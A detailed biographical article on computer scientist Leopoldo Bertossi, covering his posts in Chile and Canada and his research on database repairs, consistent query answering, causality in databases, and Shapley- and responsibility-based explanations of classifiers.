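# Leopoldo Bertossi: career and research, from database theory to explainable AI

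## Who is Leopoldo Bertossi, and where has he worked?

Leopoldo Bertossi is a Chilean computer scientist, trained as a mathematician, who works on databases and explainable AI. The databases he studies are relational, which means they hold data in tables, where each row is called a tuple. A query is a question put to the database, such as "who earns more than 5,000?", and an integrity constraint is a rule the data should obey, such as "each employee has one salary". Bertossi helped found the study of how to query databases that violate their integrity constraints. Since about 2020 he has also published on classifiers, which are programs, usually learned from data, that assign a label to an input, such as "grant" or "refuse" to a loan application. Explainable AI is research on methods that show why an AI system gave a particular output, such as why a classifier labelled a loan application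 "refuse".

He approaches both subjects through mathematical logic. Bertossi and Pardal (2025), in *Sufficient Explanations in Databases and their Connections to Database Repairs*, define a relational database as a finite set of atomic facts. Each fact is a tuple, so the row that gives an employee called Rojas a salary of 5,000 becomes Salary(Rojas, 5000). A Boolean query is a sentence that is true or false of the set, such as ∃x Salary(x, 5000), which means "somebody earns 5,000". Without the ∃x, x is free and the answer is the list of people who earn that sum. Conjunctive queries, which recur throughout his work, test whether several facts occur together. They are monotone, meaning that adding tuples can change the answer from "no" to "yes" but never the reverse.

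Constraints can be written in the same notation. Negating a Boolean conjunctive query gives a denial constraint, a rule that forbids the combination of facts the query describes. A database violates the constraint exactly when the answer to the query is yes. If comparisons between values are also allowed, "each employee has one salary" becomes the constraint that there are no x, y and z such that Salary(x, y) and Salary(x, z) are both in the database and y differs from z.

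Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses an equally simple example for classifiers. A program takes an entity with four features, each 0 or 1, and returns a label, also 0 or 1. Its inner workings may be too complex for anyone to follow, as in a huge neural network, so he allows for treating it as a black box and observing only which inputs give which outputs. His own work is mostly on local explanations, which explain the label for one input, rather than global ones, which explain how the classifier behaves overall.

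### Santiago, 1975–2001

Bertossi's first job was as a full-time statistical consultant at Empresa Nacional de Computación (ECOM), Chile's state computing company. *Leopoldo Eduardo Bertossi Duran*, his entry in the directory of Chile's national research agency, ANID, dates the job to 1975 and 1976. His three degrees are all in mathematics from the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, in Santiago. He received a bachelor's with honours in 1976, a master's in 1982 and a doctorate in 1988, according to his *Research Profile*.

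He was teaching well before the doctorate. ANID lists him as an assistant professor of mathematics at the same university from 1982 and an associate professor from 1988. *Leopoldo Bertossi*, a biography from his later employer, Carleton University, describes him as joining the faculty only after the doctorate, which looks like a simplification. In 1992 he became an associate professor in the School of Engineering's Department of Computer Science, which he chaired at some point before he left in 2001. ANID also dates the mathematics post to 2002 and lists both posts as full time. That can't be literally right, since he was in Canada by 2002, so the later years in mathematics were probably nominal.

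Between his doctorate and his move to engineering, he spent two years abroad as a visiting assistant professor, at the University of Toronto in 1989–90 and the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee in 1990–91. According to Carleton University, both visits were in computer science departments, so he had begun to change fields before he moved to engineering.

His papers changed with it. The bibliography *Leo Bertossi*, which lists at least 149 publications from 1990 to 2025, starts with an article in pure logic, on a formal language and topological products. In 1994 he published work on circumscription, an AI technique for drawing default conclusions by assuming that as few things as possible are abnormal. SCDBR, a program for reasoning about database updates, appeared the same year. SCDBR and several later papers used the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change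 the world; here the world is a database and the actions are updates to it. Such descriptions raise the frame problem, which is how to state concisely everything that an action leaves unchanged. In 1995 Bertossi published on the solution by Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at Toronto. The visiting year there may well have led him to this work, though the dates alone don't prove it.

In a 1996 paper, Bertossi addressed how to automate proofs that a database's integrity constraints would hold. By 1998 he was writing about "almost consistent" databases, where some constraints had already failed, and the 1999 paper on consistent answers from inconsistent databases followed. Fondecyt, the Chilean state's fund for basic research, paid for both lines of work. ANID lists four Fondecyt projects under his name. Three concern the logic of actions, updates and change, and the fourth is "Handling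 Inconsistency in Databases".

He was also president of the Chilean Computer Science Society, in 1996 and again in 1999–2000. The society made him its first honorary member, in 2000 according to ANID and in 2003 according to Bertossi. The later date is a little more plausible, because in 2000 he was still president or had only just stepped down. ANID says he was honoured for his contributions to the society and to the development of computer science in Chile.

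### Ottawa, 2001–2019

In 2001 Bertossi moved to Carleton University in Ottawa as a full professor of computer science, and he stayed for 18 years. His research group there was called Intelligent Information Systems and Data Analytics. Carleton describes his main subject as managing inconsistency. He looked for ways to handle contradictions in data when someone uses it, instead of the usual remedy of cleaning the data.

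Bertossi also held several appointments outside the university alongside his professorship. In 2003 he became a Faculty Fellow of IBM's Center for Advanced Studies, which pairs university researchers with IBM staff, and he remained one for several years. DeepAI's *Leopoldo Bertossi* places the fellowship at the centre's Toronto laboratory. In 2004 he published a paper on inconsistent databases at the centre's conference. He was in the Distinguished Speakers Program of the ACM, the international society for computing, for four years from 2007. He visited Vienna in 2006, where he held a fellowship from the Wolfgang Pauli Institute and did research at the Technical University, and at other times he was a visitor in Berlin, Bolzano and Marseille.

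The largest collective project of these years was a national research network called "Data Management for Business Intelligence". The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), Canada's public funder for those fields, funded it. Business intelligence means analysing an organisation's own data to support its decisions, and contradictory customer records will spoil the analysis however good the software is. Bertossi led the network's data quality theme from 2008 to 2012. He calls the theme "Adaptive Data Quality", while Carleton calls it "Data Quality and Data Cleaning". The word "adaptive" fits his publications at the time, including the 2010 paper *Data Quality Is Context Dependent*. From 2011 he also wrote a series of papers on matching dependencies, which are rules for deciding when values in two records should be made the same, typically because both records describe one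 person or thing.

He kept working with colleagues in Chile. *Leopoldo BERTOSSI* (2024), a CV from his later employer SKEMA Business School, lists a 2013 article on querying inconsistent spatial databases, written with Andrea Rodríguez and Mónica Caniupán, who hold posts at the universities of Concepción and Bío-Bío. He and Caniupán had also built the Consistency Extractor System, software that gets consistent answers from inconsistent databases, and described it in 2010.

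Most of his honours date from the second half of his time at Carleton, and all the academic ones among these come from Latin America. Universidad Privada Antenor Orrego, in Peru, gave him an honorary doctorate in November 2015. In 2017 the Brazilian Computer Society gave him a plaque for his contribution to computer science in Latin America. That year he also became the first Fellow of the Alberto Mendelzon Workshop, an annual meeting on the foundations of data management named after a Toronto database researcher. ANID records that the steering committee chose him for his contributions to data management in the region. *Leo Bertossi* lists a paper by him at every workshop from the third, in 2009, to the twelfth, in 2018.

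### Overlapping posts since 2018

From 2018 Bertossi held several positions at once, in two countries. One was in industry, as a senior computer scientist at the software company RelationalAI from 2018 to 2020. Bertossi locates the company in Berkeley, California, and ANID locates the job in Toronto; both can be right if he worked for the Californian company from Canada. ANID also lists the job as part time, which explains how he could combine it with a professorship. Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez's *Researchers* describes him as a member of RelationalAI's "Academic Network", so he had some academic tie to the company as well as a job there.

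Bertossi still holds his other 2018 appointment, as a senior researcher at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD) in Chile. The institute studies the theory behind data management and data science, which is close to what he had worked on for two decades. DeepAI describes it as a ten-year initiative funded by the Chilean government. If the ten years began about when he joined, the original term ends around 2028. ANID dates his role from 2019, but his own profile and DeepAI's both give 2018, which seems safer. Because the role is part time, he has been able to keep it through every change of employer since.

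In 2019 he retired from the Carleton chair and became professor emeritus, with what Bertossi calls "Independent Graduate Supervisor Status", so he continued to supervise research students in Ottawa. That year he also became a full professor in the Faculty of Engineering and Sciences at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private university in Santiago, where he directed the master's and doctoral programmes in data science. He gave up the professorship and the directorship in July 2022, though ANID's outdated entry still shows the post as current.

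Bertossi kept a looser connection with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. His profile still lists him as a Senior Fellow and graduate supervisor there. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) supports this, since it lists a student address at the university for Felipe Azúa.

His next full-time post was back in Canada, where he became a professor at the Montreal campus of SKEMA Business School, a French institution, in July 2022. He belonged to the SKEMA Centre for Artificial Intelligence. His research changed little there. *Leo Bertossi* lists nine items for 2023, almost all of them on logic, databases or the explanation of classifiers, and three of the nine address the same problem about neural networks.

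In 2022, Bertossi became an international research collaborator of CENIA, Chile's national centre for artificial intelligence research. That year he also began leading a two-year project on data analytics and machine learning under STIC-AmSud, a programme for cooperation between France and South America. He coordinated the project's partners, which were Paris V and Rennes universities in France, the University of Buenos Aires, and Uruguay's Universidad de la República.

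In 2023 NSERC awarded him a Discovery Grant, its standard form of support for an individual researcher's programme, for "Explanations and Interpretation in Machine Learning". It pays Ca$41,000 a year until 2027, or about Ca$205,000 in total, a modest sum more likely to support a student or two than a laboratory. An earlier Discovery project was titled "Causality in Data Management: Foundations and Applications", so the subject of his Canadian funding had moved from databases to machine learning by the time he was at SKEMA.

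He appears to have left SKEMA during 2024, after about two years, though the exact date is unclear. SKEMA Business School still listed him as a professor in a CV dated 25 April 2024. That October, a European AI conference published a paper by Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, which lists his affiliation as Universidad San Sebastián, in Santiago, alongside his emeritus title and IMFD. He could have held the SKEMA and San Sebastián posts at the same time for a while. Carleton University's science faculty profile, *Leopoldo Bertossi*, still describes him as a SKEMA professor, but the bibliography marks that affiliation as former.

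The 2025 paper with Azúa also lists Bertossi at Universidad San Sebastián, so the affiliation was not an error on a single paper. He seems to have held the post briefly, since the November 2025 paper with Pardal lists him only as an emeritus professor at Carleton and a researcher at IMFD.

Bertossi's most recent listing of his positions, on the May 2026 paper about diagnosis and causality, again gives Carleton and IMFD and adds an adjunct professorship at Western University in London, Ontario. None of the three is normally a full-time post. Half a century after his consultancy at ECOM, he seems to have no single main employer and continues to publish from both Canada and Chile.

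## What did he contribute to database theory?

Bertossi's main contribution to database theory is a definition of which query answers remain reliable when a database violates its integrity constraints. He published it in 1999 with Marcelo Arenas, then a colleague in Santiago, and Jan Chomicki of the State University of New York at Buffalo. Much of his work over the next two decades was on how to compute such answers and what else the definition could cover.

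### From updates to inconsistency

In the mid-1990s he worked mostly on keeping databases consistent. Reiter's solution to the frame problem gives each table a single axiom that describes how updates affect it. Under the axiom for a table of employees, a row is in the table after a transaction if and only if the transaction inserted it, or it was already there and the transaction did not delete it. The axiom therefore also covers rows that the transaction does not change. *SCDBR* (1998), by Bertossi, Arenas and Ferretti, describes a reasoning program that uses axioms of this kind.

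In this setting, one can prove by induction that an integrity constraint always holds, by showing that it holds in the initial database and that every permitted transaction preserves it. The proof does not cover data that arrived in other ways. For example, two companies may each keep one salary per employee, then merge their tables and find two salaries for someone who worked at both. A new constraint may also apply to old data that nobody checked against it.

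The 1998 paper on "almost consistent" databases, also with Arenas and Chomicki, already used residues, the main tool of the 1999 paper. Residues come from semantic query optimisation, which uses integrity constraints to make queries run faster. Bertossi had co-written a practical study of that subject in 1996, so the technique seems to have been available before the definition.

### The 1999 paper

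Chomicki, in his survey *Consistent Query Answering*, credits François Bry with first noticing that inconsistent databases need a different notion of "answer". Bry proposed ignoring any data involved in violating an integrity constraint. This avoids relying on doubtful data but also discards useful information. If a table that should have one address per student lists Smith in both Los Angeles and New York, we can't even conclude under Bry's method that there is a student called Smith.

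Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, instead considered every minimal way of fixing the data. A repair of a database D is a database D′ with the same table structure that obeys the constraints and differs minimally from D. The difference is the set of tuples that one would have to delete or insert:

Δ(D, D′) = (D ∖ D′) ∪ (D′ ∖ D)

A repair is a consistent database that differs minimally from the original, meaning that no other consistent database can be reached by making only some of the same changes. An answer to a query is consistent if it holds in every repair.

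Chomicki illustrates the definition with a table like this one in his 2006 slides, also called *Consistent Query Answering*:

| Name | City | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Redmond | 20M |
| Gates | Redmond | 30M |
| Grove | Santa Clara | 10M |

Each name may have only one city and one salary, so the two Gates rows conflict. There are two repairs:

- (Gates, Redmond, 20M) and (Grove, Santa Clara, 10M)
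- (Gates, Redmond, 30M) and (Grove, Santa Clara, 10M)

Deleting both Gates rows would also restore consistency, but it isn't a repair, because deleting one is enough.

A query for whole rows has one consistent answer, the Grove row, since neither Gates row is in both repairs. A query for name and city has two, Grove in Santa Clara and Gates in Redmond, because the Gates rows differ only in salary. It is also consistently true that Gates earns either 20M or 30M.

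The definition needs adjusting for totals. The sum of salaries is 30M in one repair and 40M in the other, so no single number is a consistent answer. In 2001 Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki proposed giving the narrowest interval that contains the result from every repair, here 30M to 40M.

Adding data can also remove consistent answers. The tuple (Gates, Redmond, 20M) was a consistent answer until somebody entered the 30M row. Consistent answers are therefore not monotone, even for conjunctive queries, which is one reason the standard methods can't be applied directly.

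In *Consistent Query Answering in Databases* (2006), Bertossi calls the repairs auxiliary objects. Nobody has to carry them out, and the inconsistent database stays as it is. Listing all the repairs would usually be impractical. If n people each have two conflicting rows, there are 2ⁿ repairs, which is more than a trillion for 40 people.

The 1999 paper avoids the list by rewriting the query. Write Emp(x, y, z) for "x is in city y with salary z". The query for whole rows becomes:

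Emp(x, y, z) ∧ ∀y′∀z′ (¬Emp(x, y′, z′) ∨ (y = y′ ∧ z = z′))

This query returns rows whose name has no other row with a different city or salary. The added condition is the residue, the part of the constraint left after one of its Emp facts has been matched with the query. If the residue involves facts that other constraints restrict, the procedure adds residues for those too, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example, both Gates rows fail the condition and the Grove row passes. Standard database software can run the new query on the original data in time polynomial in the size of the database.

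Arenas and colleagues proved that the method terminates and gives the right answers for queries that combine facts with "and" and "not", under constraints that relate at most two facts at a time. With some larger constraints, the rewriting may never terminate.

The 1999 procedure also misses answers to queries that leave out a column. The query for name and city is ∃z Emp(x, y, z), and adding the same residue inside it returns only Grove, even though "Gates in Redmond" holds in both repairs. A better rewriting of this query would only need to check that every row for a name has the same city, but the procedure doesn't find it. For some other queries, no such rewriting exists.

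### Repair programs

Bertossi and his co-authors then developed a more general method using answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which each solution of a problem is a model of the program. A model is roughly a set of facts that satisfies all the program's rules and contains nothing the rules don't justify. They wrote programs whose models are exactly the repairs.

In *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki did this with defaults and exceptions. By default every tuple of the original database stays and nothing new comes in. Exceptions, which take priority, apply where a constraint fails. Bertossi's 2006 overview has a simpler version, which for the salary example contains this rule:

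Emp′(x, y, z, d) ∨ Emp′(x, u, v, d) ← Emp(x, y, z), Emp(x, u, v), z ≠ v

The right-hand side describes a violation, in which two rows have the same name but different salaries. The left-hand side lists the ways to fix it, with d marking a row for deletion. A similar rule handles cities, and another keeps every row not marked d. The program then has two models, one without the 20M row and one without the 30M row. To answer a query, one adds a rule for it and keeps the answers that follow in every model. The query for name and city now correctly returns both people.

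Some constraints also allow insertions. Suppose every row of table P must also be in table Q, but (a, b) is only in P. The rule then allows either deleting (a, b) from P or inserting it into Q.

Repair programs can handle any first-order query, meaning any query written with "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". They also cover most constraints used in practice, including references from one table to another, as long as the references don't form a cycle. But this generality makes them slower. Early answer-set systems had to hold everything in main memory, and Chomicki describes them as suited only to relatively small databases. According to his slides, INFOMIX, a data-integration system that used repair programs, was tested on up to 50,000 tuples, while ConQuer, which used rewriting, was tested on up to eight million.

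Bertossi and Mónica Caniupán worked on closing this gap. In 2005 they published ways of optimising repair programs, and their Consistency Extractor System used such programs to answer queries. In 2009 they and Loreto Bravo extended consistent answers to data warehouses, which are databases organised for analysis.

### Easy and hard queries

The main objection to the approach is that consistent answers can be computationally hard to find, whatever the method. For a yes-or-no query, one repair in which the answer is "no" is enough to show that "yes" is not a consistent answer. Checking a given repair is quick, but finding the right one may mean searching through exponentially many. Wijsen reports in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* (2019) that the problem is coNP-complete for conjunctive queries even when the only constraints are keys, such as "each name has one row".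 Computer scientists generally expect that no algorithm solves coNP-complete problems quickly on every input.

Adding constraints that link tables makes the problem harder. If the links can form cycles and repairs can insert new values, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. Bertossi also points out that the hardest decidable cases are exactly as hard as evaluating repair programs, so although the programs require a lot of computation, no other method would need much less in those cases.

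Later work showed that many useful queries are still easy to answer. Chomicki's slides contrast joining a non-key column to a key with joining two non-key columns. Suppose one table lists each employee's department and another lists each department's city. The first should have only one row per employee, and the second only one per department. "Does anyone work in a department that has a listed city?" is easy to answer. An employee with two conflicting rows counts whichever row is correct, as long as both departments are in the second table, so one can check the employees one at a time.

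Now suppose the tables give each employee's city and each shop's city. The question "Is there a city with both an employee and a shop?" is hard. Finding a repair in which the answer is "no" means reserving each city for employees or for shops while leaving every employee and shop a permitted row. Reserving a city for one employee's sake may leave several shops without a permitted row. This search is a version of satisfiability, the textbook example of a hard search problem.

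Ariel Fuxman and Renée Miller identified a broad class of easy queries in 2005. Queries in this class never use the same table twice, and any join from a non-key column must match the other table's whole key. With Fazli, they built ConQuer, which rewrites such queries into SQL, the standard database language. On artificial databases with up to 50% conflicts, the rewritten queries took little longer than the originals.

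That answers the objection fairly well, but only in part. Wijsen notes that calling a class of queries coNP-complete means only that at least one query in it is hard, and many practical ones may not be. Researchers have since classified queries in finer detail for databases with one key per table. For other kinds of constraint, the boundary between easy and hard queries is still largely unknown.

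### Other repairs, and dirty data

With Andrei Lopatenko, Bertossi also studied repairs that minimise the number of changes rather than the set of changes. Wijsen gives an example with the rows (a, b), (c, b) and (c, d), where neither column may contain duplicates. Deleting the middle row restores consistency, and so does deleting the two outer ones. Both results are repairs in the 1999 sense, but only the first requires the fewest changes.

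Deleting a whole row is often too drastic. In a census, for example, one wrong age shouldn't remove a person. Bertossi, Bravo, Lopatenko and Enrico Franconi therefore studied repairs that change individual numbers as little as possible. Bertossi's overview gives the example of a shop where customers under 18 may not have a credit line above 50 or pay more than 25 for an item. A 15-year-old has a credit line of 52 and has bought items for 27 and 26, and a 16-year-old has a credit line of 51. One repair lowers all four amounts to their limits, and the squared changes add up to 2² + 2² + 1² + 1² = 10. Another raises the first customer's age to 18 and lowers the second's credit line by 1, for a total of 3² + 1² = 10, so the two repairs rank equally. Finding a repair with the smallest total is hard in general, but for constraints like these a fast algorithm gets within a constant factor of the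 minimum.

Bravo, who has a doctorate from Carleton according to a staff profile at UDD, a Chilean university, was one of his most frequent co-authors in these years. Much of their joint work was on data spread over several sources, which the person querying it may be unable to clean because they don't control the sources. They wrote on systems that present many sources as one database, and on networks of databases that exchange data, with different levels of trust between them. Andrea Rodríguez worked with Bertossi and Caniupán to adapt repairs and consistent answers to spatial databases, where a constraint may concern shapes and positions, such as a ban on overlapping land parcels.

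His work on data quality also covered errors that break no key, such as two records for one customer under slightly different names. With Solmaz Kolahi and Laks Lakshmanan he studied matching dependencies together with matching functions, which specify the value that results when two values are merged. He and Jaffer Gardezi studied which queries remain easy to answer under such rules. Zeinab Bahmani, his doctoral student at Carleton, developed ERBlox with him and Nikolaos Vasiloglou. The system combines matching dependencies with machine learning to find and merge duplicates. With Mostafa Milani he studied how data quality depends on context. For example, whether a hospital temperature reading is good enough may depend on the ward and the instrument, which are not in the table. They described such contexts in extensions of Datalog, a rule language for databases, and studied how to answer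 queries in those languages efficiently.

### Reception

The field generally treats the 1999 paper as its starting point. Özçep (2020), in the lecture *Database Repairs*, lists it as "The paper which started it all", and Wijsen also dates consistent query answering from it. Neither of them worked on the paper. Chomicki, who co-wrote it, describes it in his survey as the framework for most later work. By 2006 he counted more than 30 active researchers and 80 to 100 publications in the field. Bertossi's book on the subject, *Database Repairing and Consistent Query Answering*, followed in 2011.

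In 2019 the ACM Symposium on Principles of Database Systems (PODS), which had published the paper, invited Bertossi to speak about it in Amsterdam. The talk was for *Gems of PODS*, a series on results that have been highly influential in the PODS community and beyond. Christos Papadimitriou gave the only other talk in the series that year.

The research has been weaker in practical use. In slides from 2006, Chomicki described it as "99% technology, 1% applications" and warned that the many definitions of repair could overwhelm users. He added that people often want only the repair. That criticism has some force, since a company that can find out Gates's real salary has little need for a theory of what it can conclude without knowing it. Wijsen's 2019 survey concentrates on the theory and leaves out operational systems.

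The idea of repairs has spread furthest among researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that states facts and rules formally. In *Repair-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Data* (2024), Bienvenu describes an active line of research there that applies repairs to knowledge bases, which combine data with an ontology (a set of general statements such as "every professor is a member of staff"). Bertossi has found other uses for repairs, including the study of causes in databases. In *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023), he remarks that repairs now have "a life of their own", apart from the query answering for which he and his co-authors introduced them.

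## How did he move from databases to explainable AI?

Bertossi came to explainable AI through his work on explaining query answers. From 2014 he studied which tuples cause an answer, and in 2020 he and his co-authors applied the same idea of a cause to the inputs of a classifier. In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2020) writes that his interest in explaining machine learning began in RelationalAI's academic network. By then he had a definition of a cause, a measure of its strength and several results on how hard both are to compute.

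### Causes of query answers

He began this work with Babak Salimi, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at Carleton. *Causality in Databases* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2014) connected causes of query answers with database repairs and with consistency-based diagnosis, which uses a logical model of a system to find its faulty parts. Reiter, whose solution to the frame problem Bertossi had used in the 1990s, proposed this kind of diagnosis in 1987.

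The definition of a cause came from earlier work. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had defined actual causes, Hana Chockler and Halpern had added responsibility as a measure of a cause's strength, and Alexandra Meliou and colleagues had applied both ideas to databases in 2010. A tuple is a counterfactual cause of a "yes" answer if deleting it alone changes the answer to "no". A tuple is still an actual cause if deleting it has this effect only after certain other tuples are deleted, as long as those other deletions alone leave the answer at "yes". The other tuples form a contingency set. The tuple's responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set.

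*From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (Bertossi and Salimi, 2015) includes an example, given here with names in place of its symbols. Dora, Bob and Carla are members of a committee. Dora voted for Carla, Carla voted for herself, and Bob voted for Ana, who isn't a member. The database has one tuple for each membership and one for each vote. The query is "Did a member vote for a member?", and the answer is yes.

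| Tuple | A smallest contingency set | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Carla is a member | empty | 1 |
| Dora voted for Carla | Carla's vote | 1/2 |
| Carla voted for Carla | Dora's vote | 1/2 |
| Dora is a member | Carla's vote | 1/2 |
| Bob's membership, Bob's vote | not causes | 0 |

To link causes to repairs, Bertossi and Salimi treat the answer as a forbidden outcome, under the denial constraint "no member votes for a member". There are three minimal sets of deletions that repair the database:

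- Carla's membership
- Dora's vote and Carla's vote
- Carla's vote and Dora's membership

Any tuple in one of these sets is an actual cause, and the rest of the set is its contingency set. Because the set is minimal, deleting everything in it except the chosen tuple leaves some violation, so the answer is still yes. Deleting that tuple as well makes the answer no. Conversely, every actual cause belongs to one of these sets, so one can find every cause from the repairs. A tuple's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest deletion set that contains it.

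This link let Bertossi and Salimi use 15 years of research on repairs to study causes. They proved that deciding whether a tuple's responsibility exceeds a given bound is NP-complete for conjunctive queries, so a fast general method is unlikely. The problem is much easier when the bound is high. For example, finding causes with responsibility above 1/4 only requires checking deletion sets of up to three tuples. Users can also declare some tuples exogenous, which means they take those tuples as given and rule them out as causes. Someone who only wants to question the votes could declare the list of members exogenous.

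Responsibility can give odd results, however. In an example that Bertossi and Pardal use, six tuples record the links in a network with three separate routes from a to b, which have one, two and three links. The query is true if there is any path from a to b. Making it false requires breaking all three routes, so each link has responsibility 1/3. Yet the direct link seems more important than the others, since it connects a to b on its own.

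Salimi, Bertossi, Dan Suciu and Guy Van den Broeck responded in 2016 with the causal-effect score. To calculate it, they treat each tuple as present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. A tuple's score is the probability of "yes" when it is present minus the probability when it is absent. "Yes" is certain with the direct link, and without it the probability that another route is complete is 1 − (3/4 × 7/8) = 11/32, so the direct link scores 21/32 (about 0.66). Each link on the two-link route scores 7/32 (0.22), and each on the three-link route 3/32 (0.09).

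### Sharing the credit

Bertossi concedes that this score "may look rather ad hoc and arbitrary". A firmer basis came from game theory, in work with Ester Livshits, Benny Kimelfeld and Moshe Sebag. Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, used the measure that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the players in a game. If G(S) is the result that a set S of players achieves, and there are n players, the Shapley value of player p is:

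Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (G(S ∪ {p}) − G(S)), summed over all sets S that don't contain p

For a query answer, the players are tuples, and G(S) is 1 if the tuples in S make the answer "yes" and 0 otherwise. For a monotone query, a tuple's Shapley value is the probability that adding it changes the answer to "yes" when the tuples are added to an empty database in random order. In the network, this is about 0.58 for the direct link, 0.13 for each link on the two-link route and 0.05 for each link on the longest route. The six values add up to 1, and they rank the links in the same order as the causal effect does.

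Shapley's measure appeals largely because it is the only one that satisfies a particular set of conditions. Livshits and colleagues also proved that the causal-effect score equals the Banzhaf power index, an older measure of voting power that gives every set S the same weight. This result largely answers the objection that the causal-effect score is arbitrary.

Computing Shapley values can be slow, since the number of sets doubles with every tuple. For yes-or-no conjunctive queries that use no table twice, the four authors found exactly which ones allow the values to be computed in polynomial time. For every two variables in the query, the lists of facts that mention each must be either disjoint or nested. "Does anyone have both a phone and a car?", written Phone(x, y) ∧ Car(x, z), passes this test. "Does anyone with a scholarship take a course in English?", written Scholarship(x) ∧ Takes(x,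 y) ∧ English(y), fails it because the lists for x and y share Takes but neither contains the other. Computing exact values for queries that fail is as hard as some of the hardest counting problems, but the authors give a randomised method that approximates them as closely as one likes in polynomial time.

### From tuples to loan applicants

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the concept of responsibility to classifiers. Four of its five authors, Bertossi, Maximilian Schleich, Dan Suciu and Zografoula Vagena, were affiliated with RelationalAI. Schleich and Suciu were also at the University of Washington, and Jordan Li was at Carleton.

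For a classifier, one changes feature values instead of deleting tuples. In an example from the May 2026 paper, a classifier gives the input (1, 0, 0, 1) the label 0. Changing the first value to 0 changes the label to 1, so that value is a counterfactual cause with responsibility 1. Changing only the second value has no effect, and neither does changing only the third and fourth. Changing all three gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which gets the label 1. The second value is therefore an actual cause, with the third and fourth as its contingency set. If no smaller set works, its responsibility is 1/(1+2) = 1/3.

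Real features often have many possible values, and a change to an unusual one makes a poor explanation. In the 2020 paper, a bank refuses Alice a loan, and the only earlier customer who matched her in everything but birthplace, and got a loan, came from Luxembourg. Telling Alice that her birthplace was the reason would be misleading if nearly all other birthplaces lead to refusal. The authors therefore average over the values that occur in a population. Writing 1 for "refuse", they define their score, RESP, as:

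RESP = (L(e′) − E[L(e″)]) / (1 + |Γ|)

Here Γ is the set of other features changed, e′ is the applicant after those changes, and e″ is e′ with the value of the feature being scored drawn at random. The changes in Γ must leave the label L at 1. E is the average. The calculation starts with an empty Γ and enlarges it until the score is no longer zero, using the new values that give the highest score.

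Bertossi and his coauthors compared RESP with SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee had introduced in 2017. SHAP treats the applicant's feature values as the players in Shapley's formula. G(S) is the average label among people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. The scores add up to the difference between the applicant's label and the population's average label, and some can be negative.

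Both scores require a probability distribution for the population, but in practice only a sample is available. One option is a product distribution, which keeps the frequency of each value but treats the features as independent. The authors proved that SHAP is intractable under it, even for some simple classifiers whose workings are known. The other option, using only the people in the sample, keeps the correlations between features but makes RESP useless, because the sample rarely contains someone who differs from the applicant in one feature alone. The authors used the product distribution for RESP and the sample for SHAP.

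Their main test used credit data from a public challenge set by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The data covered 10,459 applicants, with 23 features and a label for whether each applicant would make a payment more than 90 days late. They rebuilt a two-layer model that Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues had designed for the challenge. That model came with its own method of explanation, the "FICO explanation", which uses the model's internal weights, whereas RESP and SHAP use only its outputs. The rebuilt model labelled 1,020 of the 1,975 applicants in the test set as bad risks, and the authors explained those decisions.

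RESP and the FICO explanation most often ranked the same feature first, the number of months since the last credit inquiry, excluding the past week. SHAP never ranked it first. RESP also often ranked an external risk estimate first, which the FICO explanation never did. For one applicant, raising this estimate from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision. The FICO explanation ranked two features of the applicant's payment history above this estimate, though changing either of them would not have reversed the decision.

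The paper describes RESP as "very close" to the FICO explanation, which seems too strong. Bertossi and his coauthors compared the top four features from each method, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. The average was 0.276 for RESP and FICO, 0.213 for SHAP and FICO, and 0.263 for RESP and SHAP, so the lists mostly differed. The comparison with SHAP is also uneven because the methods used different distributions. The coauthors suspect that SHAP neglected credit inquiries only because it had to rely on the sample. To save time, they allowed at most one contingent change for RESP, and 101 of the 1,020 applicants got no explanation.

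They also tried both scores on 284,807 card transactions, some of them fraudulent, after grouping the numerical values into ranges. RESP mostly chose the same top features with 10 ranges as with 500, but the computing time rose from under four minutes to about 11 hours. SHAP did worse with narrower ranges because fewer transactions shared a value.

### Making SHAP practical

Bertossi then worked with Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet and Marcelo Arenas, his co-author from 1999, to find classifiers for which SHAP is feasible. In papers from 2021 and 2023, they proved that, under product distributions, SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits. These are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates in which the branches entering an "and" gate share no features and the branches entering an "or" gate are never true together. Probabilities can therefore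 be multiplied at "and" gates and added at "or" gates.

Decision trees fall within this class. According to Cifuentes and colleagues, computing SHAP scores is intractable for Boolean circuits in general, for logistic regression and for perceptrons, which are single artificial neurons. So SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for a model simple enough for people to read. Even for trivial classifiers, they are no longer easy to compute once the features depend on each other in fairly simple ways.

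Some neural networks can be translated into circuits of this kind. In 2023 Jorge León and Bertossi did this for binary neural networks, whose internal values are restricted to two options, and computed SHAP on the resulting circuit. The translation can take a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once for each network.

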